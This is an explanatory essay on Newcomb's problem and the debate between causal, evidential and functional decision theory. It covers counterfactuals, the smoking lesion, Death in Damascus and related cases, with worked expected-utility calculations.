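# Newcomb's Problem, Timeless Decision Theory and the Meaning of "What Would Happen If I Chose Otherwise"

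## Newcomb's problem and the ideas needed to discuss it

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. It concerns a choice made after somebody else has predicted it and acted on the prediction. Philosophers have argued about the problem since 1969, and that argument largely led to the split between causal and evidential decision theory, the two standard accounts of rational choice.

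Two boxes stand in front of you. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and you keep whatever is inside. Before you arrived, a predictor with an excellent record forecast your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that you would take both. The predictor has now gone away, and you know all of this.

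| | The predictor expected one-boxing | The predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Writers differ on how accurate the predictor is. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives it a record of 99% correct, while *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) uses 90%. The original version required only that you have enormous confidence in the prediction. It also specified that the opaque box stays empty if the predictor expects you to toss a coin, which closes the loophole of choosing at random.

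William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, thought up the problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it in 1963 from Newcomb's friend Martin Kruskal of Princeton, and published it in 1969 in "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". Both boxes were opaque in that paper, as Schmidtz and Wright point out; later authors made the small one transparent because that version is easier to explain. Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* introduced the problem to a wider public in July 1973. Readers sent in more than 650 pages of letters, and Nozick agreed to go through them. His response takes up most of Gardner's 1974 column, "Reflections on Newcomb's problem".

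### Two principles in conflict

The argument for one-boxing uses expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome, and in this literature a dollar usually counts as one unit. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Taking a ticket with a one in four chance of winning $100 therefore has an expected utility of 25.

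The ticket is a simple case because nothing you do alters the odds. Often the probabilities differ from act to act. A student is likelier to pass an exam if she revises, so in working out whether to revise she needs the probability of passing given that she revises, and the probability of passing given that she doesn't. These are conditional probabilities: the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. Nozick (1991), in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, writes the resulting formula, for an act A with possible outcomes O₁ to Oₙ, as

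EEU(A) = P(O₁ | A) × u(O₁) + … + P(Oₙ | A) × u(Oₙ)

where P(O₁ | A) is the probability of the first outcome given the act and u(O₁) is its utility. Richard Jeffrey had set out the general formula in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Apply it to Newcomb's problem and one-boxing wins easily, since the million is very probably there given that you one-box and very probably missing given that you two-box (with a 99% predictor the figures are $990,000 and $11,000).

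The argument for two-boxing uses dominance. One act dominates another if it has the better result in every state the world might be in. Before you choose, the million is already either in the box or not. In either case, you get $1,000 more by taking both boxes, which is the difference between the upper and lower entries in each column of the table.

Dominance reasoning can mislead when the choice affects how likely each outcome is. Our student might reason that an evening off is pleasanter than an evening of revision whether she passes or fails, but this overlooks that the evening off makes failing more likely. Many of Gardner's correspondents thought the two-boxer was making the same mistake, and they noticed that the argument depends on how one draws the table. If the columns are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", two-boxing pays $1,000 in the first and $1,001,000 in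 the second, while one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and nothing, so neither choice dominates.

This suggests the rule that you should rely on dominance when the probabilities of the states are the same whatever you do, and maximise conditional expected utility otherwise. By that rule you should one-box. Nozick formulated the rule in 1969 and then rejected it because of cases like the following.

### The inherited disease and the smoking lesion

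A man knows that his father was either S, who carried a gene for a painful disease that kills people in their thirties, or T, who did not. The gene also brings a tendency towards the scholarly life. The man must choose between graduate school and professional baseball, and he would be somewhat happier as an academic whether or not he dies young. He reasons that he has probably inherited the gene if he picks graduate school and probably hasn't if he picks baseball, so he chooses baseball. In Gardner's column, Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's choice doesn't affect who his father was, only what he and anyone watching him should believe about it.

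Nozick saw a weakness in the story. If the gene works by making people want to be scholars, the man learns all he can about whether he has it by noticing what he wants, before he chooses.

Later writers most often use the version called the smoking lesion. It descends from a hypothesis, which Schmidtz and Wright attribute to Fisher, that a gene causes both smoking and lung cancer, and that smoking does not cause the cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an imaginary world in which an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer. Among people without the lesion, 1% get the cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. An agent who can neither detect nor control the lesion values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000. The question is whether she should smoke.

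Her four possible outcomes have the same values as those in Newcomb's table. If she is going to escape cancer, she gets 1,001,000 by smoking and 1,000,000 by refraining; if she isn't, she gets 1,000 by smoking and nothing by refraining. Smoking therefore dominates. But smoking is also a sign of the lesion, and the stakes are so unequal that the conditional formula favours refraining even if the lesion is only about a tenth of a percentage point more probable given that she smokes than given that she refrains. Most people find that absurd, for the same reason they find the baseball player absurd.

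Nozick asked one-boxers how Newcomb's problem differs from the case of the man with two possible fathers, where they agree that dominance is the right guide even though the probabilities vary with the act. In 1969 he proposed that conditional probabilities should count against dominance only when they reflect an act's influence on the state of the world. Choosing baseball doesn't affect who the man's father is, and taking one box doesn't affect a prediction already made, so on this proposal you should two-box.

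He did not think the parallel settled the matter by itself. Whatever makes one case clear and the other puzzling might also be a reason to decide them differently, so anyone who argues from a parallel must explain why the hard case looks hard. He applied the same standard to one-boxers who compared the problem to a game in which the human openly moves first.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent cannot consistently one-box and smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares, who defend functional decision theory, reply that Newcomb's problem differs from the smoking case in a way that matters, because the predictor works from an accurate model of the agent, while a lesion contains no model.

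### What "if I had" can mean

The two sides also disagree about what would have happened if a player had chosen differently. A two-boxer who has just collected $1,000 will say "if I had taken one box, I would have got nothing", while a one-boxer will reply "if you had taken one box, you would have got a million". Both sentences are counterfactuals, statements about what would happen if something, usually something false, were true.

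Counterfactuals differ from ordinary "if" sentences about what is actually so, as a well-known pair of examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, since somebody killed him. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is a much bolder claim, and a person could accept the first sentence but think the second is false.

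A single counterfactual can be understood in two ways. Khoo's *Backtracking counterfactuals, revisited* adapts an example from Frank Jackson. Smith is standing at the edge of a twenty-storey roof. He is rational, does not want to die, and can see that there is no net below, only concrete. He steps back. You say, "If he had jumped, he would have died." Beth disagrees. She argues that Smith would not have jumped without a net, so if he had jumped, there would already have been a net and he would have lived.

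You and Beth agree on every fact about the roof, the concrete and Smith, but you disagree about which facts to keep in the imagined case. You keep the bare concrete, so you have to imagine Smith acting out of character. Beth keeps his character and changes what was underneath him. Her claim is a backtracking counterfactual, which means that the past would have been different if the present had been different.

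Khoo thinks the reading without backtracking is the normal one, and his best evidence is your relief that Smith stepped back. That relief makes sense only if jumping would have killed him, and Beth's argument doesn't make it seem silly. But it is easy to prompt the backtracking reading. Khoo cites a 2013 experiment in which Gerstenberg and colleagues showed people a small causal network where event A causes B and C, and either B or C is enough to cause D. All four events had happened. The experimenters asked whether D would have occurred if B had not, on a scale from −1 (no) to 1 (yes). The average answer was 0.5 among people who got this question first, and 0 among people who were first asked whether A would have occurred without B. Thinking about the cause of B had evidently led some of the second group to imagine that A, and therefore C, had not happened either.

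That is evidence about how people interpret such sentences, but it doesn't settle which interpretation a person should use when making a choice. The right choice in Newcomb's problem depends on the answer, with the contents of the opaque box corresponding to the missing net.

### Determinism, prediction and policies

The roof story becomes harder if the world is deterministic, meaning that its state at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every other time. If the world is deterministic and Smith in fact stepped back, then a world in which he jumps must either differ from ours throughout its past or break our laws at some point. David Lewis, whose account of counterfactuals Khoo discusses, chose a small breach of the laws shortly before the jump.

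Newcomb's problem does not require determinism. Several of Gardner's correspondents calculated that, if you care only about expected money, the conditional formula favours one-boxing whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Nozick added that determinism and predictability are separate. Events could follow from laws whose consequences no computation could work out, so they would be determined but unpredictable. A forecaster who saw ahead in time could also predict a choice that nothing had caused.

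A further distinction is between an act and a policy. An act is one thing done on one occasion, such as stopping at this red light. A policy is a plan that assigns an action to every observation an agent might make, including stopping on red and going on green. The best act now may differ from the one the best policy prescribes when other people respond to the policy before the agent acts. This possibility influenced some of Gardner's readers, who said that if the predictor was going to study them after they had begun thinking about the problem, they would do their best to settle on one box. A few hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take both. Nozick remarked that they underestimated the predictor.

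### How people divide

Nozick wrote in 1969 that nearly everyone he asked found the answer obvious, but that "these people seem to divide almost evenly on the problem". Philosophers were still divided in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, in which 39.0% accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.2% accepted or leaned towards one, and 30.8% gave some other answer, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. These are percentages of the 1,071 who answered, and they add up to slightly over 100% because respondents could endorse more than one answer. Another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. The 48 decision theorists in the sample favoured two boxes more strongly, by 73% to 21%, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*.

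Other people have mostly chosen one box. Of the first 148 letters to *Scientific American* that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one-boxing and 37 two-boxing, while the other 22 proposed some way of cheating or denied that the situation was possible. But *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two online experiments with opposite results, both using a game-show version of the problem. In the first, 84.8% of 99 participants one-boxed. For the second, the experimenters added a sentence saying that the machine had gathered its information before the show, and they quizzed participants on what would happen if the machine was wrong as well as if it was right. They also recruited through a different website. This time, 66.3% of 92 participants two-boxed. The experimenters suspect that the quiz caused most of the change, because an earlier study with similar wording and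 no quiz had still found 65% for one box. Both experiments discarded about seven in ten of the people recruited, mainly for failing checks on attention and understanding, so neither figure is a good estimate of what the public thinks.

Newcomb was a one-boxer. Nozick began as a lukewarm two-boxer, but by the 1990s, as Slate recounted after his death, he had come to think that both arguments deserve some weight. He pointed out that even resolute two-boxers would leave the clear box behind if it held only $1, and that nearly all one-boxers would take it if it held $900,000.

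### Three readings of "if I took both boxes"

Causal decision theorists suppose that you take both boxes and that everything before the choice, including the contents of the opaque box, stays as it actually is. Evidential decision theorists treat your taking both boxes as evidence about the world, and so suppose that the opaque box is probably empty. Timeless and functional decision theorists suppose that your current reasoning leads to taking both boxes wherever it occurs, including in the predictor's model of you.

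## Causal decision theory: holding the past fixed

Causal decision theorists compare acts by asking what would happen if the agent did each one, and they keep fixed everything the agent cannot now influence. Robert Stalnaker suggested a formula for this in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, and Gibbard and Harper worked it out in their 1978 paper. For an act A with possible outcomes O₁ to Oₙ, the value of the act is

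U(A) = P(A □→ O₁) × u(O₁) + … + P(A □→ Oₙ) × u(Oₙ)

The counterfactual "A □→ O₁" means that if you were to do A, the first outcome would follow. P(A □→ O₁) is your credence in that sentence, or how strongly you believe it on a scale from 0 to 1. The conditional formula behind the one-boxing argument is the same, except that it uses P(O₁ | A) instead of P(A □→ O₁).

In Newcomb's problem the replacement changes the answer. With the contents of the box held fixed, one-boxing would get you whatever the box contains now. Let q be your credence that it is full. Then one-boxing is worth 1,000,000q, and two-boxing is worth 1,001,000q + 1,000(1 − q) = 1,000,000q + 1,000, so two-boxing is worth 1,000 more whatever q is.

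A player who is 99% sure that the box is full values taking one box at 990,000 and taking both at 991,000. A player who is 99% sure that it is empty values them at 10,000 and 11,000. The conditional formula compared 990,000 for one box with 11,000 for two, in effect taking one figure from each player. A causal decision theorist thinks that is a mistake, because when you choose, you have a single level of confidence that the box is full, and both acts should be valued using it.

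### The most similar world

All this assumes that the contents of the box would be the same if I took one box, so causal decision theory needs an account of counterfactuals that rules out backtracking.

On Stalnaker's account, "if A were so, O would be so" is true when O holds in the possible world most similar to ours among those where A holds. A possible world is a complete way things might have been. The account depends on what makes worlds similar. In 1975 Kit Fine raised the example of Nixon and the nuclear button. Most people accept that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world where he pressed it but the wiring failed and life went on looks far more like ours than a world in ruins.

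Lewis replied in 1979 that overall resemblance is the wrong standard. He ranked the considerations in order of importance:

1. Avoid large, widespread breaches of our laws of nature.
2. Make the stretch of space and time in which the facts match ours perfectly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local breaches of the laws.
4. Give little or no weight to facts that match ours only approximately.

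If the wiring fails, the world afterwards still doesn't perfectly match ours. Nixon remembers pressing the button, his fingerprint is on it, and light from the scene is leaving through the window. Removing every trace would take an enormous miracle. An approximate match counts for almost nothing, so the world with the failed wiring has no advantage to offset its extra breach of the laws.

Suppose that you took both boxes and the opaque one was empty. In the closest world where you take only the opaque box, history is the same as in ours until a moment before your choice, including the prediction and the empty box. Then a few neurons fire differently, in a small breach of our laws, and you take the opaque box and get nothing. A world where the predictor foresaw this choice would have to depart from ours earlier, so it would match our history for less time and be less close. Dorr, in *Against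 Counterfactual Miracles*, is among those who reject the small breach, and that disagreement matters when a bet is about the laws themselves.

Stalnaker's account also assumes that there is always a single closest world, which Lewis did not assume. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* (2024), shows how the formula can fail without this assumption. Suppose a bet costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads, so you would lose either $99 or $100 by taking it. Suppose also that there is no fact about how the coin would land if you bet. Then neither "I would lose $99" nor "I would lose $100" is true, your credence in each is zero, and the formula gives the bet a value of zero, the same as declining it.

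### Dependency hypotheses, imaging and interventions

Lewis's formula of 1981 avoids the problem. It uses dependency hypotheses, each of which is a complete account of how the things you care about depend causally on your present act. You work out what A would be worth if a given hypothesis K were true, and average over the hypotheses:

U(A) = P(K₁) × V(A and K₁) + … + P(Kₙ) × V(A and Kₙ)

A hypothesis can specify chances instead of outcomes. The coin bet needs only one such hypothesis, that if I bet, heads will have a chance of one half. This gives the bet its correct value of −$99.50.

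Newcomb's problem needs two hypotheses, one for each column of the payoff table. If you give them credences of q and 1 − q, you get the same sums as before and take both boxes. Lewis insisted on using the plain credence P(K). Replacing it with P(K | A) gives the conditional formula again, which favors one-boxing. Over Newcomb's problem, at least, the causal and evidential theories disagree only about which of these credences to use.

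Jordan Howard Sobel and James Joyce (the decision theorist) used a more general method called imaging. When you condition on an act, you discard all the worlds where you don't do it and scale up the rest. When you image on it, you discard nothing. Each world passes its probability to the closest world, or worlds, where you do the act. Take a player who faces a 99% accurate predictor and thinks it equally likely that she will take one box or two:

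| | Her credence now | After conditioning on one-boxing | After imaging on one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, million there | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| One box, million missing | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Two boxes, million there | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Two boxes, million missing | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning and imaging are both supposition functions, rules that turn an agent's probabilities into the ones it uses when it supposes that it takes a given option. Conditioning on one-boxing raises the probability of the million from 0.5 to 0.99. Imaging leaves it at 0.5, because imaging moves each world's probability to a world where the box has the same contents.

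The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a way to do much the same thing without possible worlds. In his graphs, each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from every cause to each of its direct effects. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the player's state of mind before the game to the prediction and to her choice. Another runs from the prediction to the contents of the box, and the contents and the choice both have arrows to the payout. To model an intervention on the choice, we set its value directly, erase the arrow leading into it and leave the rest of the graph unchanged. The choice then carries no information about the player's earlier state of mind, so the probability of a full box stays at q, and the expected payout is again $1,000 higher for two-boxing.

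These arrows represent only physical influence. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which defends functional decision theory, rejects that restriction. Advocates of the theory also object that causal agents imagine interventions that could not happen.

### Counterfactuals or causes?

Philosophers disagree about what makes causal decision theory causal. Hedden (2023), in *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, argues that they have conflated two theories. One judges an act by what would probably happen if you performed it, and the other by what it would cause. He thinks the first is correct.

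In one of his examples, as Gallow retells it, you want a window broken, and somebody else's rock is already on its way to it. If you throw your own rock, which takes some effort, it will knock the other one aside and break the window. Your throw would cause the breakage, but the window will break whatever you do, so there is no reason to throw.

Gallow agrees about the throw but denies that it counts against causal decision theory. He separates two relations. One event can cause another, as a throw can cause a breakage. The second relation, which he calls causal influence, holds when *whether* you throw affects *whether* the window breaks, and here it does not. Dependency hypotheses concern causal influence, so on Lewis's formula you should keep your rock. The usual slogan, that you should do whatever has the best expected effects, is therefore slightly wrong.

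In another example you can go for a walk before dinner or stay at home, and you care only about having the walk and about whether dessert will be cake. Nothing causes itself, so Hedden suspects that a causal theorist must ignore the value of the walk. But Lewis's formula gives a value to the act and the hypothesis together. With the numbers Gallow supplies, walking scores 3 and sitting at home scores 1. (A third kind of case depends on deterministic laws.)

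Gallow has the stronger argument about the history. Stalnaker, Gibbard, Harper, Lewis, Sobel and Joyce all stated their theories in counterfactual terms, and Brian Skyrms, who preferred to speak of factors outside the agent's influence, accepted a counterfactual version of his own theory. The remaining disagreement is narrower and concerns cases where nothing settles what outcome an act would have. Lewis thought there would still be a definite chance of each outcome. Hedden doubts this, as did Joyce, who asked what the chance is that a child you never had would have become a dentist. None of this affects Newcomb's problem, where the contents of the box are already settled and every version of the theory favours two-boxing.

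### A Newcomb problem that somebody could stage

Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory, has called Newcomb's problem a science-fiction situation that nobody will ever face. Neal (2026), a statistician at the University of Toronto, disagrees in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. He thinks vagueness about how the predictor works has kept the argument going for 57 years. The predictor he describes is essentially a well-funded pollster who is willing to act unethically.

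It sorts people into categories by ordinary facts such as where they were born, how tall they are and whether they have studied philosophy. Suppose that 80% of potential players belong to a group in which 5% would one-box, and the other 20% to a group in which 55% would. A predictor that predicts the majority choice in each group is right about 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. To be equally accurate for both, it can predict one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. It is then right 77% of the time whichever choice a player makes, far above the 50.05% at which the conditional formula starts to favour one-boxing.

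The predictor needs to know how each group behaves, and people's answers to hypothetical questions are a poor guide. So it stages fake games, bribes witnesses to vouch for its record, and counts what players do. If the counts can't support the accuracy it advertised, it advertises a lower figure and tries again with new players. Once the counts match the advertised figure, it can run honest games.

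There is a little evidence that this would work. In 1992 Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people, who had just played a series of prisoner's dilemmas, that a program had used their answers to predict their choice in a Newcomb problem. No such program existed, but the experimenters found afterwards that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. As Neal points out, they picked the rule using the same 40 people, so these figures are probably too high.

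It is harder to ensure that a player's choice still gives her evidence about the prediction once she accounts for everything else she knows. If she knows her category and how the predictor treats it, she already knows the chance that her box is full, and her choice gives her no further evidence. Both theories then favour taking two boxes, and the case is no longer a Newcomb problem. Neal finds this fault in a published story about a game show where the host's oracle asks a philosophy student only whether she studies philosophy. The student knows that philosophy students nearly always two-box, so she can work out that the box is empty.

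The problem still works if players don't know their category, which is plausible when the category depends on brain volume or a gene variant. It can also roughly work when they do know. Neal calculates what a player should believe if she knows her own group and the size of each, but has no idea how either group tends to choose. With an advertised accuracy of 70% and groups of 80% and 20%, she should give the prediction a 71.7% chance of being right if she is in the larger group and 63.1% if she is in the smaller. Real players know much more about themselves, and Neal admits that only a trial could show whether the setup would work for them, but his argument requires only that we can imagine it working without magic.

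Neal works out what you should do in such a game through a series of cases, starting with the smoking lesion, where nearly everyone agrees that you should smoke. He first changes the lesion so that it affects how people reason but not what they desire. Everybody wants to smoke and knows that smoking is harmless, but people with the lesion are more likely to use a decision rule that favours smoking. He thinks you should still smoke.

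Next comes what he calls the impersonal Newcomb problem. The predictor makes one prediction for the entire population. If most people would one-box, it puts a million in every opaque box; otherwise it leaves them all empty. You learn only that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%. If you begin with no view about which, and you think of yourself as typical, then your own one-boxing should make you 80% confident that most people one-box:

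0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

So the conditional formula favours taking one box, just as in the standard problem. Yet everyone's opaque box has the same contents, so in any population the two-boxers get exactly $1,000 more than the one-boxers. Each person takes her own choice as a sign of what the majority does, which is why one-boxers expect to be rich and two-boxers expect to be poor.

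In the standard problem, by contrast, the prediction varies from player to player. Neal thinks this changes only the number of hidden connections. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in church, diet, reading and ancestry. Any of these might help explain both how a player chooses and how the predictor classifies her. If you knew exactly which connections existed, he argues, you would take both boxes, just as you would smoke if you knew whether you had the lesion. He concludes that, since this is true of every possible set of connections, you should take both boxes even when you don't know which set is the real one.

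Ahmed rejects this last step. Your choice is a sign of what is in the box before you learn about the connections but not afterwards, so he sees nothing odd in the right choice changing when you learn about them. To assume otherwise, he says, begs the question against evidential decision theory. I think that reply is fair, but it doesn't explain why the two-boxers in the impersonal problem always do better.

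Neal suggests that the two sides argue instead about the lesion that changes how people reason, the simplest case where he expects them to disagree. His predictor also complicates the distinction Yudkowsky and Soares draw between Newcomb's problem and the smoking case, because it works from categories rather than from a model of the agent.

### When the predictor has to simulate you

Sorting people into categories gives a predictor only limited accuracy, because a person's choice might depend on whether a particular memory surfaces or whether her pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation. Neal argues that a predictor that is, say, 99.99% accurate would have to simulate the player's thoughts in detail, along with the room she is sitting in. He also assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. The simulation would then be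 conscious, and its experience would be just like the player's. So when you are in front of the boxes, you can't tell whether you are the player or the simulation.

That changes the causal calculation. If you are the real player, taking one box loses you $1,000. If you are the simulation, your choice causes the predictor to fill the real box, so taking one box gains the real player $1,000,000. With equal credence in each, the advantage of one-boxing is

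½ × (−1,000) + ½ × 1,000,000 = 499,500

A causal decision theorist should therefore take one box, without giving up any part of the theory. If Neal is right, the cases where one-boxing seems most compelling are not evidence against causal decision theory.

The result depends on what the simulation wants. If you would not care about the real player on discovering that you were the simulation, only the first half of the sum matters to you, and you should take both boxes. Neal finds this indifference bizarre in someone who is never sure which of the two she is. He also acknowledges a gap in the argument, since a model might be too detailed to count as a statistical category and still too crude to be conscious. A functional decision theorist can say that this is the interesting case, because a program could reproduce someone's reasoning about two boxes without having any experiences.

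An artificial intelligence running on an ordinary digital computer would be easy to copy perfectly. Neal sets that case aside as a different problem, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs would be two minds or one.

### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem, your credence that the opaque box is full may fall as you become surer that you will take both boxes, but causal decision theory's advice stays the same. Gibbard and Harper adapted an old story to show that in other cases the advice can change with your credences. A man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. Death works from an appointment book, drawn up weeks ago from very reliable predictions of where people will be. The man can stay in Damascus or travel to Aleppo, and he will die if he is in the city named in the book.

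Suppose that the predictions are 99% reliable, and let p be the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo. His credence that the book names Aleppo is 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p), or 0.01 + 0.98p. If he is 90% sure that he will go, he should be 89.2% sure that Death will be there. By the causal calculation, staying offers an 89.2% chance of survival and going offers 10.8%, so he should stay. But as he becomes more confident that he will stay, p falls, and once it is below 0.5 the same calculation favours going to Aleppo. Fusco (2023) calls this feature of causal decision theory "decision dependence".

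One response is to require that a choice be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best once you take into account that you have decided on it. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing passes this test. In the Damascus case, neither city passes, so the requirement rules out both of the man's options.

Skyrms treated deliberation as a process that takes time. The man shifts his probabilities towards whichever act looks better, revises his beliefs about the book and calculates again, until neither act looks better than the other. Here that happens at p = ½, where each city offers a 50% chance of survival. Frank Arntzenius proposed in 2008 that a rational agent should end deliberation in such a balanced state. Joyce argued in 2012 that acting on the first calculation would ignore readily available evidence, which the man gets by noticing which way he is leaning. Joyce holds that once the man has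 used all of this evidence, he may pick either city.

Neal illustrates how this might happen with a variant of Newcomb's problem that has the same instability. The player sees a display showing "1" or "2" and can press a button to switch between them. When a hidden timer runs out, the number showing becomes final. Whichever number is showing, she soon has reason to switch, so she keeps pressing the button. The final number is effectively random, although she never decided to choose at random.

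These replies explain how the man can stop deliberating, but the 50% chance of survival they leave him with is strange, because he still knows that the predictions are 99% reliable and so also believes that he has only a 1% chance. Ahmed made the problem clearer by offering the man, for a small fee, a coin whose result Death could not have predicted. Letting the coin choose the city would give him a real 50% chance. But whatever he believes about the book, the causal calculation gives him a 50% or better chance in at least one city, and he can choose that city for free, so he never has a causal reason to buy the coin.

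## Evidential decision theory and counterfactuals that change the past

An evidential decision theorist in Damascus would buy the coin, because a 50% chance of survival is much better news than a 1% chance. Ahmed states the rule behind this choice in *Evidential Decision Theory*: "Do what you most want to learn that you will do."

In Newcomb's problem the rule gives the one-boxer's sums. With a predictor that is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers, the conditional formula gives

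One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

Two boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

To find the break-even point, replace 0.99 with an unknown reliability r. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000r, and two-boxing is worth 1,001,000(1 − r) + 1,000r, or 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r. The two are equal when 2,000,000r = 1,001,000, so you should take one box if r is above 0.5005.

The threshold is this low because the clear box holds so little. If it held $900,000, the same calculation would put the threshold at 95%. Against a 99% predictor the formula would still favour one box, by $990,000 to $910,000, yet Nozick remarked that nearly all one-boxers would take both boxes in this case. Perhaps these one-boxers imagine a less accurate predictor, won't accept a 1% risk of getting nothing, or had reasons besides evidence for taking one box. Spohn (2012) notes in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*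 that even Jeffrey, who devised the theory, changed his mind about Newcomb's problem several times.

### Choosing between whole histories

Ahmed (2014), in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, thinks that we choose between sets of complete histories that were separate all along. He considers it misleading to picture a decision as people tend to, with a single past and several possible futures. In most of the histories where you take one box, the predictor foresaw it and the box is full. These histories also differ from the two-boxing ones in the unknown causes of your choice, usually in microscopic ways that nobody cares about. One-boxing doesn't alter the prediction, but it does settle which kind of history is yours, including its past.

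This reflects a view of the agent as part of nature. Ahmed writes that our decision-making is as open to outside influence as our digestion. Pearl's interventions, by contrast, cut the choice off from its causes.

A causal decision theorist can accept that choices have causes and still deny that you should choose an act because it would be good news. So Ahmed must also argue that causal beliefs add nothing useful. His 2014 book opens with the sentence "Causality is a pointless superstition", but he defends only the word "pointless". He grants that there are causal relations and asks what use it is to believe in them. Evidential decision theory needs only an agent's credences and utilities, but causal decision theory also needs hypotheses about what causes what. Ahmed thinks causal decision theory should therefore have to justify these extra hypotheses by giving better advice in at least one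 case. Probabilistic independence also has an exact definition, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out, while philosophers still argue about what causal independence is.

Schwarz, in *Reading Evidence, Decision and Causality*, shares Ahmed's distrust of causation as a basic ingredient of the world but doesn't think causal decision theory needs it. The theory can be stated in terms of what would be the case if you chose each option, without settling how to analyse such claims. Schwarz also thinks the evidential theory's advantage in simplicity depends partly on the starting point. Ahmed begins with an agent who ranks propositions by how welcome they would be as news. If he had begun with one who ranks them by how good it would be if they were true, causal decision theory would have been the neater theory. Schwarz still concedes that the evidential theory is conceptually simpler.

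The dominance argument does not settle the dispute either. Weirich (2015), in a review of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, notes that the two sides also disagree about when dominance applies, so each side's version of the principle already contains its answer to Newcomb's problem.

That leaves particular cases, and much of Ahmed's book describes schemes for taking money from people who give causal beliefs a special role. Two involve bets on the past and on the laws of nature. Another uses a quantum-mechanical device that the physicist David Mermin described. A source sends signals to two receivers that can't communicate with each other. Each receiver has a switch with three settings and displays "yes" or "no". The readings always agree when the switches match, but only a quarter of the time when they differ. You set the switches differently and bet either on agreement, which pays $2, or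 on disagreement, which pays $1. Going by the frequencies, a bet on agreement is worth 50 cents and a bet on disagreement 75 cents.

But suppose you are sure that the switches don't affect the source, and that nothing at one receiver affects the other. Since matching switches always give matching readings, both receivers must hold the same three answers, one for each setting. At least two of any three yes-or-no answers are alike, so the probabilities of agreement for the three pairs of settings must add up to at least 1. Some bet on agreement is therefore worth at least as much as every bet on disagreement. If the $2 prize rises slightly, that bet is worth more than every bet on disagreement. Ahmed challenged any causal theorist who accepts the setup to play him, expecting to win a dollar every four runs on average.

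A causal theorist can reply that the receivers do influence each other, which Lewis's account of causation, among others, arguably allows. Ahmed answers that he can adjust the prizes so that his argument still applies to anyone who isn't certain of this influence.

### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

The main objection to evidential decision theory is the smoking lesion. Smoking is bad news about the lesion, so the theory seems to tell the agent to give up a harmless pleasure in order to avoid a bad sign. Its defenders usually answer that she has already had the bad news. They call this the tickle defence, after the "tickle", or urge, to smoke. It goes as follows:

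1. The lesion makes people smoke only by making them want to smoke.
2. Before she chooses, the agent knows how strongly she wants to smoke.
3. Once she has taken that into account, her choice tells her nothing more about whether she has the lesion.
4. Cancer is therefore equally probable given either act. She enjoys smoking, so the conditional formula tells her to smoke.

Suppose 100 people have the lesion and 100 don't. Ninety of those with the lesion feel the urge, as do ten of those without it. Among the people who feel the urge, 80% smoke, compared with 10% of those who don't.

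| | How many have the lesion |
|---|---|
| All smokers | 73 of 90 (81%) |
| All abstainers | 27 of 110 (25%) |
| Smokers who felt the urge | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Abstainers who felt the urge | 18 of 20 (90%) |

Across the whole population, smoking is a strong sign of the lesion. But a woman who notices the urge falls in the last two rows, where the probability of the lesion is 90% whether or not she smokes.

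Lewis doubted the second step, because people can act on desires they aren't aware of. *Against Newcomb* (2025) recounts José Luis Bermúdez's 2018 reply that an agent faces a Newcomb problem only if she can work out what both theories recommend, which requires knowing her own probabilities and utilities. This is a good answer for an idealised agent, but it doesn't help with the first step. Neal's altered lesion changes how people reason but not what they desire, so their choice could still be evidence of the lesion. In that case an evidential decision theorist may have to abstain, and say that abstaining is right.

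The defence may also prove too much. Ellery Eells applied the same reasoning to the boxes in a 1982 argument that Spohn summarises. The choice and the prediction are correlated, but neither causes the other, so they must have a common cause. That cause can affect what you do only through the beliefs and desires from which you decide, and you are aware of those. Your choice therefore gives you no further evidence about the prediction, so evidential decision theory also recommends taking both boxes.

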